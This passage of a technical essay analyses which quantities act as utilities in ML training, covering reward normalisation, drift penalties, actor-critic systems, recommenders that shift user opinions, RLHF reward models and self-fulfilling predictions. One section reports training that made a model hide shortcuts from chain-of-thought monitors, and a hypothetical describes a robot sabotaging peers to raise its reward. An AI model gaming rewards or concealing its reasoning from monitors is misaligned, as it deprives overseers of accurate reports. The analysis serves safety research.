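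because the probabilities always add up to 1. Rewarding success with 1 and failure with 0 therefore has the same average effect as giving 0 for success and $-1$ for failure. The sign of a reward means nothing by itself.

The baseline does change how noisy training is. In the two-action example at $p = 0.5$, with rewards of 1 and 0, the gradient from a single episode is either 0.5 or 0, with an average of 0.25. With a baseline of 0.5, both actions give exactly 0.25. If we add 5 to both rewards and use no baseline, the gradient is either 3 or $-2.5$. The average is still 0.25, but a short training run could easily move in the wrong direction. An experimenter who compared two such runs might mistake the noise for an effect of the reward.

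Adding a constant to the reward is only guaranteed to preserve the best policy if the total added is the same whatever the system does. Suppose a robot can end an episode early by returning to its dock, and engineers add 1 to the reward at every time step. The robot now earns more by staying out longer, so the change affects its best policy.

### Scale, order and group normalisation

Many methods for training language models generate a group of answers to the same question and compare them with each other. Group normalisation subtracts the group's average reward and divides by its standard deviation:

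$$M_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_n)}$$

Suppose four answers earn rewards of $(1, 0, 0, 0)$. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so subtracting the average from each reward and dividing by the standard deviation gives multipliers of about $(1.73, -0.58, -0.58, -0.58)$. If the successful answer earns 10 instead, the average is 2.5, the standard deviation is 4.33 and the multipliers are the same. An experimenter who multiplies every reward by ten and retrains will therefore find no change in the agent's behavior, but moving the reward from the first answer to the second will produce a clear change, because training then reinforces a different answer.

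The multipliers depend on the sizes of the rewards as well as their ranking. Rewards of $(3, 2, 1, 0)$ give multipliers of about $(1.34, 0.45, -0.45, -1.34)$. If we raise the best answer's reward from 3 to 10, the ranking stays the same but the multipliers become about $(1.70, -0.32, -0.57, -0.82)$, so training discourages the second-best answer instead of reinforcing it.

Ordinary utilities also stay equivalent when we add a constant or multiply by a positive number, but only if we use the same constant and multiplier in every situation. Group normalisation rescales the rewards for each question separately. Suppose engineers decide the kitchen matters ten times as much as the hall, and multiply only the kitchen's rewards by ten. A system that maximises expected reward should now favour the kitchen when it must trade one room off against the other. But if the training code normalises each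 room's rewards separately, the engineers' change has no effect.

We can work out what this training maximises when rewards are 0 or 1 and groups are large. If the robot succeeds with probability $p$, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the expected update follows

$$\frac{\nabla_\theta p}{\sqrt{p(1-p)}} = \nabla_\theta \left( 2 \arcsin \sqrt{p} \right)$$

For one room, the policy that maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ also maximises $p$. For several rooms, the best policies for the two objectives can differ. Suppose one set of weights would raise the success rate in the kitchen from 0.5 to 0.6, and another would raise it in the hall from 0.9 to 0.98. The kitchen weights give the higher average reward, since they raise $p$ by 0.10 against 0.08, but the hall weights score higher on the normalised objective, since they raise $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ by 0.36 against 0.20. The test would label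 the reward as the utility, but the training doesn't maximise the reward's expected value.

Normalisation also affects the dispute about whether a slight advantage could make a network seek reward. With plain rewards, an advantage of 0.01 gave a gradient of 0.0025 at $p = 0.5$. If nothing else makes rewards differ within a large group of answers, dividing by the standard deviation raises the gradient to 0.5, which is also the normalised gradient for an advantage of 1. This weakens Byrnes's reply that other pressures could outweigh a slight advantage when training uses normalisation, at least on questions where every answer would otherwise earn the same reward.

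If a model includes the multiplier as a variable downstream of the reward, the test moves the utility label from $R$ to $M$, as it did with the updated weights. But the multipliers in a group always add to zero, so no policy can raise their average. Treating $M$ as the utility makes more sense for a single attempt. Suppose four robots train in the same flat and would each get a reward of 1, making all four multipliers zero. If one robot unplugs the others after cleaning its own room, the rewards become $(1, 0, 0, 0)$ and its multiplier rises to 1.73. Training reinforces the sabotage even though the average reward has fallen from 1 to 0.25. This can't happen if the attempts run separately, because no attempt can affect another's reward.

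### The penalty for drifting

Engineers often penalise a network for moving too far from a reference model, usually the network as it was before reinforcement learning. One reason is that a reward model may be unreliable on unusual outputs. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities differ from those of the reference model. The objective becomes

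$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[R] - \beta \sum_a \pi(a \mid s) \log \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)}$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by $e^{R/\beta}$ and rescales them to add up to 1.

Suppose the dirt is on the right, so driving right earns 1 and driving left earns 0, but the reference robot drives left 99% of the time. The best policy drives right 2.7% of the time with $\beta = 1$, 60% with $\beta = 0.2$, and 99.6% with $\beta = 0.1$.

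To see whether the penalty is a second utility, we can split it into two parts:

$$\beta\, \mathbb{E}_\pi[\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(a \mid s)] + \beta H(\pi)$$

The first part scores each action by how likely the reference model was to take it. This score is an ordinary utility, which we can draw as a node with arrows from the state and the action. The test would also detect it. If both directions earn the same reward, the trained robot copies the reference robot, so replacing the reference robot with one that usually drives right reverses the trained robot's policy. The replacement has no effect if the score doesn't depend on the action.

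The second part is the entropy of the policy. It depends on the probabilities of all the actions, including those the robot didn't take, so an ordinary utility node can't represent it. A single decision-maker with only ordinary utilities never needs to randomise, but under the best policy for $\beta = 0.2$, the robot drives left 40% of the time.

Engineers can also impose a limit, by choosing the policy with the highest reward among those within a certain distance of the reference model. The limit restricts which policies are available and isn't a quantity to be traded off against reward. A suitable limit gives the same result as a penalty, but the two respond differently when the rewards change scale. Multiplying the rewards by ten raises the chance of driving right from 2.7% to 99.6% under a fixed penalty of $\beta = 1$, but changes nothing under a limit that only just allows 2.7%. Some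 training code continually adjusts $\beta$ to keep the distance near a target, which makes the penalty behave more like a limit.

This experiment fails if the code normalises the rewards before it subtracts the penalty, because the factor of ten disappears. Changing $\beta$ itself would be more informative. PPO's limit on the size of each update is different from either arrangement. It compares the policy with a recent version of itself, so many small updates can still move the policy far from where it started.

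### Training pressure on written reasoning

Training can also put pressure on a model's written reasoning, the text before its answer that monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) estimates the effect from an existing small run that wasn't part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the figures. During training, open discussion of shortcuts, measured by the frequency of related terms, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

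If the last two measures cover the same shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start. The number the model didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it did mention fell only from about 89 to 80. The 61% drop in terms therefore greatly overstates the change in how often the model mentioned a shortcut.

We can read this as a mechanism intervention. If a grader sees only the solution, the reasoning can affect the reward only by changing the solution. Pressure on the reasoning adds an arrow from the reasoning directly to the reward. In a comparable run where the reasoning wasn't visible, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. Google takes this as evidence that the direct pressure caused the decline.

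The words that lowered the reward became rarer, but the shortcuts did not. This fits a policy that responded to the reward used to compute the gradient. A diagram with that computed reward as its utility would have predicted fewer of those words, whether or not the shortcuts stopped, whereas using the designers' goal as the utility would have predicted fewer shortcuts.

The comparison is weaker evidence about why shortcuts became more common, because training can reinforce a shortcut just because it produces a high-scoring solution. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces trait selection decomposition, a framework for measuring how much different training pressures contribute to making a trait more common. These measurements could help separate the effect of the pressure on the reasoning from the effect of rewarding the shortcuts themselves.

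An unplanned mechanism intervention can also add an arrow from the reasoning to the reward. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8% of the written reasoning to the reward function during the training of Claude Mythos. The error also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and went unnoticed for a long time. Exposure only makes it possible for the reasoning to affect the reward. If the reward function subtracted 1 for each admission exposed to it, an exposure rate of 8% would lower the average reward for admitting a shortcut by 0.08. In the two-action example, that gives a gradient of 0.02 at $p = 0.5$ towards leaving the admission out.

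thezvi's *Gemini 4 Argon* quotes Google as saying that it avoids training directly against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal. This removes the causal arrow from the reasoning to the reward, but thezvi suggests that indirect pressure may still be making reasoning harder to monitor. The same weights produce the reasoning and the answer, so training a model not to reveal shortcuts in its answers could also change the reasoning it writes first. A diagram with separate mechanisms for the reasoning and the answer would omit this effect.

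## Critics, reward models and user models as utilities

People write the vacuum robot's reward program, and training doesn't change it. In many other systems, a network learns to increase the output of a second component that is itself learned. A recommender may train on a model of its users' clicks, and a chatbot on a network that predicts human ratings. The utility could then be either the learned component's output or whatever engineers fitted that component to. Mechanism interventions can distinguish the two, but the answer depends on whether the learned component can also adapt.

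### The actor and the critic

Actor-critic training is a common kind of reinforcement learning with two learned parts. The actor chooses actions, and the critic estimates how much reward each action will bring. Kenton and colleagues analyse a version with a single step. The critic outputs a list $Q$ with one number for each possible action. The actor takes an action $A$, which affects the state $S$, which determines the reward $R$. Each part has its own utility:

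$$Y = Q(A) \qquad\qquad W = -(R - Y)^2$$

The actor's utility $Y$ is the critic's estimate for the chosen action. The critic's utility $W$ is highest when that estimate matches the reward.

Suppose the left room is dirty, driving left always cleans it, and the reward is 1 for a clean floor and 0 for a dirty one. A trained critic estimates 1 for driving left and 0 for driving right, so the actor drives left. Now we reverse the reward program, which swaps the rewards of the two actions.

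If we hold the critic fixed and retrain only the actor, the critic's estimates are still 1 and 0, so the actor still drives left. $Y$ stays at 1 while the reward drops to 0, and $W$ falls to $-(0-1)^2 = -1$. If we retrain the critic as well, its estimates become 0 and 1, and the actor drives right.

Algorithm 1 tests each pair of mechanisms while holding all the others fixed. It therefore draws an arrow from the reward's mechanism $\tilde R$ to the critic's policy $\tilde Q$ and another from $\tilde Q$ to the actor's policy $\tilde A$, but none from $\tilde R$ to $\tilde A$. Likewise, it draws an arrow from the state's mechanism to $\tilde Q$ but not to $\tilde A$. If driving left began to make the floor dirtier, the critic's best estimates would change, but the actor's best response to given estimates would not.

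The terminal arrows are $\tilde Y \to \tilde A$ and $\tilde W \to \tilde Q$. If we redefined $Y$ as $-Q(A)$, the actor would switch to the action with the lowest estimate, even if $Y$ had no effect on $W$. The arrows from $\tilde S$ and $\tilde R$ to $\tilde Q$ aren't terminal. For instance, if we made the reward independent of the floor, the critic would no longer have any reason to adapt to how driving affects the floor. Algorithm 2 therefore finds two agents, an actor with utility $Y$ and a critic with utility $W$, and the reward is a chance variable.

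### The missing incentive

This result raises the same problem as Carey's Q-learner, where drawing the learned estimate as the utility removed the incentive to influence the floor from the diagram but did not change the robot. Paul Christiano raised a similar challenge to Kenton and colleagues in 2019, using a diagram of actor-critic training in which only the critic is an agent. Neither the state nor the reward lies on the path from $Q$ to $W$, so the path test again misses an influence that the system as a whole learns to exert.

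Kenton and colleagues fault the diagram for leaving out the actor as an agent, a mistake their algorithms would have caught. But adding the actor doesn't restore the incentive, because the actor affects the floor, which doesn't affect $Y$, and the critic affects $W$ by a path that doesn't include the floor. Carey makes the same point about the Q-learner, where adding $Q$ as a second decision with its own loss doesn't change which variables pass the path test. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the test was designed for a single agent and doesn't apply here, and that someone needs to define an incentive for the joint influence of an actor and a critic.

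Kenton and colleagues also offer a coarser diagram, $A \to S \to R$, which leaves out $Q$, $Y$ and $W$ and makes the reward the utility. The floor now lies on the path from the action to the utility, so the diagram admits the expected incentive. However, they don't explain why we may drop the critic and label the reward as the utility instead. If we could always do this, we could get any answer we liked by choosing which variables to leave out.

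### When one agent can stand for two

Jørgensen and colleagues supply the missing argument using causal abstraction, a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully summarises a detailed one. We first specify which detailed variables each simple variable stands for, and how to translate values and interventions on mechanisms from the detailed model to the simple one. We can then intervene in the detailed model, let its policies adapt and translate the outcome, or translate the intervention first and let the simple model's policy adapt. The simple model is a valid abstraction if both methods give the same distribution for every intervention we can translate. It is a strong abstraction if every setting of its mechanisms also corresponds to an intervention we could make in the detailed model.

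For the actor and critic, let $s_a$ be the probability that the floor ends up clean after action $a$, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the probabilities of getting a reward for a clean and a dirty floor. An accurate critic estimates

$$Q(a) = s_a r_1 + (1 - s_a) r_0$$

and the actor takes the action with the higher estimate. The simple model has no critic, and its agent takes the action with the higher expected reward. But the expected reward of action $a$ is also $s_a r_1 + (1-s_a) r_0$, so the two models choose the same action whatever the probabilities are. For example, if the robot succeeds in cleaning nine times in ten, driving left and right are worth 0.9 and 0 under the original reward program, and 0.1 and 1 under the reversed one. Both models predict that the robot will drive left under the first program and right under the second.

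The proof doesn't cover interventions on the critic, because the simple model has no variable for it. If we freeze the critic and then reverse the reward program, the simple model wrongly predicts that the robot will turn around. The reward is therefore the utility of a system whose critic keeps learning, while the critic's estimate is the utility of an actor whose critic is frozen. Carey's two diagrams of the Q-learner fit these two cases.

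If we freeze the actor as well, we can't recover an agent by redrawing the causal model. Jørgensen and colleagues prove, under a technical condition, that a variable in a strong abstraction can't be a non-trivial agent if none of the mechanisms it represents responds to anything.

### What the single-agent diagram takes for granted

The proof treats the critic's estimates as accurate for every action, including those the actor never takes. But $W$ only scores the estimate for the action the actor took. Suppose the critic has learned the values 0.9 for driving left and 0 for driving right under the original program, and the actor now always drives left. After we reverse the program, driving left earns 0.1 on average, so the critic lowers that estimate to 0.1. It gets no new data about driving right, so that estimate stays at 0, although driving right would now earn 1. The actor keeps driving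 left because 0.1 is more than 0. Neither the actor nor the critic can do better by its own measure unless the other changes, yet the system earns a tenth of the reward it could get. The prediction from the single-agent diagram is right only if the actor sometimes tries driving right.

The diagram also depends on how far ahead each part looks. Under the original program, an accurate critic has an average $W$ of $-0.09$, because cleaning sometimes fails and the reward isn't fully predictable. A critic that anticipated the actor's response could raise $W$ to 0 by estimating $-1$ for driving left. The actor would then drive right, the floor would go uncleaned, and the reward would always be 0, as predicted. Ordinary critic training avoids this because it treats the actor's policy as given.

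In an example by Jørgensen and colleagues, foresight instead makes it valid to model two agents as one. Two agents with the same utility each choose 0 or 1. They get 2 if both choose 1, 1 if both choose 0, and nothing otherwise. If each takes the other's choice as given, they can get stuck at 0, since neither gains by switching alone. A single agent making both choices would always pick 1 for both, so it isn't a valid abstraction of the pair. It becomes a valid abstraction if each agent chooses expecting the other to adapt. Whether two learned parts amount to one agent, and with what utility, therefore depends on how they respond to each other as well as on the graph.

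These models describe where learning settles, but little of how it gets there. Jørgensen and colleagues note that agents that learn at the same time can cycle without settling. An actor and a critic normally update together, so the reward may be a poor guide to what the actor does while the critic is still catching up.

A single-agent description may be only approximately right, but we can measure how well it predicts. Jørgensen and colleagues simulated five countries whose 1,000 citizens vote on pollution, and tested whether each country behaves like one agent when the citizens' preferences change. They compared the predictions from treating each country as an agent with a baseline that assumed pollution would stay the same. The single-agent predictions had 95% less error than the baseline when a system of payments made honest voting worthwhile, and 89% less when the median vote decided.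 When a randomly chosen citizen decided, their error was 9% larger than the baseline's. We could run a similar experiment on an actor and a critic by changing the reward program in many ways, retraining both each time, and counting how often the actor ends up choosing the action that earns the most reward.

### A recommender with a model of its users

A recommender system that earns a reward for each click may learn to change what its users want. Suppose it shows each user two posts, either both calm or both polarising. Users click on each calm post with probability 0.5. They click on the first polarising post with probability 0.4, but seeing it shifts their opinions, so they click on the second with probability 0.8. The two polarising posts therefore earn 1.2 clicks on average, and the two calm posts earn 1.0. If users' opinions didn't change, the polarising posts would earn only 0.8. The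 posts affect opinions and opinions affect clicks, so the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on the users' opinions.

Everitt and colleagues suggest instead rewarding the system for clicks predicted by a separately trained model of the user's original opinions. The posts still affect the user's later opinions, but no arrow runs from those opinions to the predicted clicks. By the path test, the system therefore has no incentive to influence them.

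Kenton and colleagues point out that this depends on where the user model comes from. Suppose engineers fit it to records of past sessions, in which users clicked on 50% of calm posts and 60% of polarising ones, the average of 40% for a first polarising post and 80% for a second. The recommender uses the model's predictions of these rates and chooses polarising posts. If users then become harder to influence, they might click on a second polarising post only 40% of the time as well. Once engineers refit the model to new records, its prediction for polarising posts falls to 40%, and the recommender switches to calm ones.

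The recommender's policy has therefore adapted to a change in how posts affect opinions, even though opinions have no arrow to its utility. The mechanised graph has a path from the mechanism of the user's later opinions to the mechanism of the utility, and from there to the policy. Kenton and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the recommender influences its users in a goal-directed way. The user model plays the same role as the critic, in that the policy responds to changes in the users only if we refit the user model.

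Everitt and colleagues had warned that the model must predict what the original user would click on, without including the effect of earlier posts. They suggested training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the system offered it individually. In the example, a model trained this way predicts 0.4 for polarising posts from the start, and the recommender chooses calm ones. The two papers don't disagree about either system, but both systems have the same influence diagram, so someone who sees only the diagram can't tell which one it describes.

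Kenton and colleagues conclude that the path test is reliable only if no arrow points into the mechanism of a non-decision variable. A user model that engineers fit to behaviour violates this condition. So does any utility that contains a learned part, unless that part is frozen or appears in the diagram as a separate decision.

### Path-specific objectives

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, make the fix by changing the objective. They call part of the world delicate if it is hard to specify a reward for and easy to harm through deliberate influence. Political opinions are an example, because there may be no acceptable ranking of the opinions a user could end up with. The price of an asset is another, because the law may forbid deliberately moving it. Leaving the delicate part out of the reward isn't enough, since the system may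 still gain by influencing it as a means to something else.

A path-specific objective ignores whatever an action achieves by way of the delicate state $Z$. The designers pick a default action $\bar a$, such as showing a neutral post. They then score each action $a$ by the utility it would bring if the delicate state were as it would have been after the default action:

$$\mathcal{U}_{a,\, Z_{\bar a}}$$

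If neutral posts do not change opinions, polarising posts score $0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8$ and calm posts score 1.0, so the recommender chooses calm ones. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent optimal for this objective has no instrumental control incentive on the delicate state, because the objective corresponds to a graph with no path from the action to that state.

We could check this with a mechanism intervention. If we change how strongly polarising posts shift opinions and retrain the recommender on the objective, its policy should stay the same. The policy may still change if neutral posts start to shift opinions, because the default action determines which opinions the score uses.

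A recommender can still shift users' opinions after its incentive to do so is removed. If users clicked on calm posts with probability 0.35, calm posts would score 0.7 and the recommender would choose polarising ones, which would shift opinions as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate state to be stable, meaning that influence without an incentive is unlikely to do harm. They compare such a state to a puzzle box that opens if someone presses the right spots but survives careless handling. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, but acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to prove that a system is stable.

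An alternative is to penalise the recommender whenever opinions move away from a baseline. This also limits side effects, but Carey explains that it gives the system an incentive to control opinions to keep them near the baseline, for which it might, for example, suppress posts by political campaigners. Carey considers this approach appropriate when the designers know how opinions should develop and want the system to defend that course, but prefers the path-specific objective when the worry is manipulation by the system itself.

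Like the definition of an instrumental control incentive, a path-specific objective refers to combinations of events that nobody can observe. To score the second polarising post, we need to know how likely a user would be to click on it if they had seen the first one but still had the opinions of someone who hadn't. Farquhar and colleagues show that, apart from effects within a single time step, experiments alone can't determine these quantities. Carey points to 2022 work by Micah Carroll and others that infers users' hidden opinions from gradual shifts in their behaviour, though this requires further assumptions.

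The score is therefore the output of a causal model, and an error in that model changes what the recommender learns to pursue. If the model counted part of the shift in opinions as the user's original taste and used 0.7 instead of 0.4 for the second post, polarising posts would score 1.1 and again rank highest. Refitting the causal model to users' behaviour could also allow opinion shifts to influence the policy again, which the objective was designed to prevent.

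### Reward models trained on human ratings

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses a learned reward model to stand in for human judgment. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes the classical version as having three phases. Engineers first train a language model on examples of good answers. They then train the reward model to predict human preferences, usually from comparisons between pairs of answers. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to increase the scores that the reward model gives the language model's answers.

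A reward model that is frozen during the last phase resembles a frozen critic. If raters begin to prefer short answers after the reward model is finished, the policy won't respond, however long the reinforcement learning continues, because the raters' new preference doesn't affect the score. The policy will respond if engineers replace the reward model with one that favours short answers. The test therefore identifies the score as the utility of this phase. Human approval can be a utility only of a longer process, in which engineers collect new ratings, refit the reward model and train the policy again.

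We might still hope to draw the longer process as a single agent with human approval as its utility. As with the critic, this requires the reward model to be accurate about every answer the policy might write. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, cites a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which training too hard against an imperfect reward model eventually reduced performance under a stronger one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) reproduces their measure, the gap between the score from the reward model used in training and the score from a held-out reward model. We would expect this gap to widen if training raises the first score for its own sake. The held-out model also only approximates what people want, so the gap doesn't directly measure how far the policy has moved from human approval.

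*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) attributes the problem to a change in the data. The reward model learns from answers by the original language model, but reinforcement learning produces a policy that writes different ones. As a result, standard training may miss the best policy even with unlimited data. The paper proposes pausing at intervals to refit the reward model to the old ratings, giving more weight to answers that the current policy is likely to write. In the simplest version, if a style made up 1% of the original answers and makes up 20% of the current ones, each rating of an answer in that style counts twenty times as much. With this method, training continued to improve the policy after the standard method had stalled.

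This adds an arrow from the policy to the reward model's mechanism, but a change in the raters' preferences still can't reach the reward model, because the ratings are old. A reward model can therefore be up to date with the policy while still reflecting the raters' old preferences. For the test to detect human approval as a utility, the experiment must include new ratings.

### Reward models that follow the policy

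*Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026) reports that engineers of leading systems now periodically collect preferences about the current policy's answers during training and retrain the reward model on them. The policy and the reward model therefore affect each other. This retraining can fail to keep the score close to human approval when the reward model is too simple to represent what people value.

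A small example shows how. Suppose a policy writes long answers with probability $p$ and short ones otherwise. Raters give short answers 1 and long answers 0.5. The reward model has a single adjustable number $\phi$, and can only score short answers as $\phi$ and long ones as $2\phi$. If we fit it to the policy's own answers by minimising the average squared error, we get

$$\phi^*(p) = \frac{1}{1 + 3p}$$

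This is always positive, so long answers score twice as high as short ones. Ordinary policy training therefore raises $p$ until every answer is long. At that point $\phi^* = 0.25$, and the reward model correctly gives long answers 0.5. It gives short answers 0.25, although people would give them 1. The policy no longer writes short answers, so new ratings don't correct the mistake.

Ordinary training treats the reward model as fixed at each step. A policy optimiser with foresight would also consider how its answers will change the next reward model. Gauthier and colleagues model this as a game in which the policy moves first and the reward model responds. They show that an optimiser with foresight would behave like an ordinary one with a different reward:

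$$\tilde r(x,y) = r_{\phi^*}(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\, \mathcal{I}(x,y) \rangle$$

Here $x$ is the question and $y$ is the answer. $\mathcal{I}(x,y)$ is how the reward model's parameters would move if this answer had slightly more weight in its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of movement that would most increase the policy's average score. An answer gets a bonus if retraining the reward model with more weight on that answer would raise the policy's scores, and a penalty if it would lower them.

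In the example with $p = 0.5$, $\phi^* = 0.4$, so long answers score 0.8 and short ones 0.4. But long answers are overrated, and retraining on more of them would lower $\phi$. The extra term is $-0.36$ for long answers and $+0.36$ for short ones, which makes the effective rewards 0.44 and 0.76. An optimiser with foresight would therefore shift towards short answers, which people prefer.

Gauthier and colleagues call the failure of ordinary training "alignment collapse". As a remedy, they add a penalty to the policy's training that approximates the missing term. In experiments with the small language model Llama-3.2-1B, this produced better-aligned answers than standard retraining. The theory assumes that the reward model has a unique best fit and gets close to it between policy updates, so it is less certain how well the result carries over to large networks.

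With ordinary training, the utility is the score from the current reward model. With foresight, it is the score from the reward model that the policy's answers will help to produce. The diagram then has a path from the answers through the parameters $\phi$ to that score, which gives the policy an incentive to influence its own reward function. A similar incentive led the agent in the grid of rocks and diamonds to alter its reward parameters. The policy's incentive is helpful in this example because raters judge the answers accurately, so overrated answers reduce later scores. If long answers fooled raters into giving them 3 instead of 0.5, retraining on more of them would raise the scores, and foresight would strengthen the preference for long answers.

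## When the objective is implicit in the training procedure

A reward model outputs a number that engineers call the reward, but some training procedures compute no such number. A language model does most of its learning by predicting text, and engineers can then train it on people's choices between answers without scoring any answer. Even when there is a reward, the final network also depends on which training run engineers judge best and keep. We can still look for utilities in these procedures by changing something and retraining, but we have to examine each procedure separately.

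### Prediction as a decision

Suppose a website predicts each evening whether a popular restaurant will fill up. It reports a probability $p$, and scores $\log p$ if the restaurant fills up and $\log(1-p)$ if it doesn't. The negative of this score is the log loss, which language models minimise when they learn to predict the next piece of text. If the true probability is $q$, the expected score is

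$$S(p, q) = q \log p + (1-q)\log(1-p)$$

and the only way to maximise it is to report $p = q$. A score with this property is called strictly proper.

We can draw the prediction $P$ as a decision, the score $S$ as a utility, and whether the restaurant fills up ($Y$) as a chance variable. If nobody reads the website, the only arrows are $P \to S$ and $Y \to S$, and the website can raise its expected score only by being accurate. Most work on scoring rules assumes that the prediction doesn't affect the outcome, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out.

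Now suppose that people do read it, and that a prediction of a full restaurant attracts more of them. The true probability then depends on the prediction:

$$f(p) = 0.75 + 0.2\,(p - 0.75)$$

If the website predicts 0.75, the restaurant fills up 75% of the time. A prediction that matches the resulting probability in this way is a fixed point. This one has an average log loss of 0.562. If the website predicts 0.806 instead, the restaurant fills up 76.1% of the time and the average loss is 0.556. The second prediction is less accurate, but its loss is lower because it makes the outcome easier to predict.

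Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, prove that this can happen with any strictly proper score. In their simulations with five outcomes and randomly generated influences, the best-scoring forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the true probabilities. A different scoring rule can make the error as small as we like when there are two outcomes, but not in general when there are more.

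The website's influence adds an arrow $P \to Y$, creating the path $P \to Y \to S$. By the path test, the diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on whether the restaurant fills up. Whether the trained system acts on this incentive depends on the training algorithm.

### Whether training gives credit for the effect

Ordinary gradient training waits for the outcome and then calculates how the score would have changed if the prediction had been slightly different and the outcome the same. The average of these gradients is

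$$\frac{f(p) - p}{p(1-p)}$$

which is zero at $p = 0.75$. The full derivative of the expected score has a second term, $f'(p)\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which gives the prediction credit for changing the outcome. At $p = 0.75$ this term is $0.2 \times \log 3 = 0.22$, so it would push the prediction higher. Ordinary training leaves it out because the code computes derivatives through the network but not through the diners. Programmers call this a stop-gradient.

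A policy gradient method includes the effect, because it reinforces predictions that led to high scores, and those near 0.806 score best on average. Oesterheld and colleagues note that a method that learns each prediction's average score and picks the prediction with the highest also includes the effect. All these methods use the same score, but ordinary gradients lead to a prediction of 0.75 and the other two methods lead to 0.806.

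An experiment can tell the two predictors apart by removing the website's influence on the diners without moving the fixed point. The fixed point has to stay the same because any accurate predictor would adapt if the restaurant filled up less often. Replacing 0.2 with 0 in the formula for $f$ achieves this, since the restaurant then fills up 75% of the time whatever the website predicts. After retraining, the predictor that uses ordinary gradients still predicts 0.75, while the one that uses a policy gradient moves from 0.806 to 0.75. Log loss determines the utility in both cases, but only the second predictor was exploiting its influence on the diners.

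People wrote most of a language model's training text before the model made its predictions, so those predictions could not influence the text. Treutlein and Hudson, in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, argue that a system trained on historical data may never learn to influence outcomes through its predictions, since doing so yields no advantage. Oesterheld and colleagues caution that the finished model may still optimise something else when it makes new predictions. In an example from *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a model learns from old stock prices, and its users then trade on its forecasts. If the model takes this into account, it could forecast a decline that comes true because the forecast causes a sell-off.

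Which fixed point a system reaches can matter more than a small loss of accuracy. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a newspaper whose AI predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Because readers respond to the prediction, 10%, 60% and 90% would all be accurate. The average log loss is 0.33 at 10% and at 90%, and 0.67 at 60%. A system that chose among the accurate predictions by score would avoid 60%, but it would be indifferent between 10%, where the bank is probably safe, and 90%, where it is probably about to fail. Ordinary gradient training doesn't choose by score. In this example, it moves the prediction to 10% if it starts below 60% and to 90% if it starts above, so an arbitrary initial value could determine whether there is a run.

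### Retraining on data the model has influenced

A predictor with no incentive to influence anything can still push a quantity steadily upwards if engineers keep retraining it on data it has influenced. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls a model performatively stable if retraining on the data that results from its use would return the same model. The paper shows that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the model's influence on the data is weak enough and the loss is well behaved.

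Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, gives the example of a video platform that predicts how long people will watch each video, and displays videos with high predictions more prominently. Suppose people would watch a certain video for 2 minutes on its merits, and each predicted minute adds $\beta$ minutes because of the better placement. Each round of retraining then sets the new prediction to the watch time that the old prediction produced:

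$$f_{t+1} = 2 + \beta f_t$$

With $\beta = 0.5$, predictions start at zero, rise to 2, 3 and 3.5 minutes, and approach 4. With $\beta = 1.5$, they rise to 2, 5 and 9.5 minutes and keep growing. An observer might conclude from this that watch time was the system's utility.

We can check whether the loop responds to accuracy or watch time by changing how people respond. Suppose prominent videos annoy people, so that $\beta = -0.5$. A system that maximised watch time would predict zero and get 2 minutes of watch time. The retrained predictor instead settles at 1.33 minutes, which is accurate but gives less watch time. The loop therefore responds to accuracy, and the earlier growth in watch time was a side effect.

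Hardt proves that penalizing large predictions can stop the growth even if the influence is strong. A suitable penalty halves the right-hand side of the formula, so with $\beta = 1.5$ the predictions settle at 4 minutes. Hardt also shows how to measure the influence from three successive models, provided nothing else about the audience changes in the meantime. When $\beta = 0.5$, for example, the prediction rises by 2 and then by 1, and dividing the second change by the first gives $\beta$.

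### Preference training without a reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, introduced, trains a language model on people's choices between pairs of answers without fitting a separate reward model. It starts from the policy that would maximise a reward $r$ under a penalty for drifting from a reference model:

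$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ is an answer, $\beta$ is now the strength of the penalty, and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If we take logarithms and solve for the reward, we get

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The first term is the implicit reward. The second depends only on the prompt. In the Bradley–Terry model, a standard model of human choices, the probability that a rater prefers answer $y_1$ to $y_2$ is $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$. Since both answers have the same prompt, the second term cancels:

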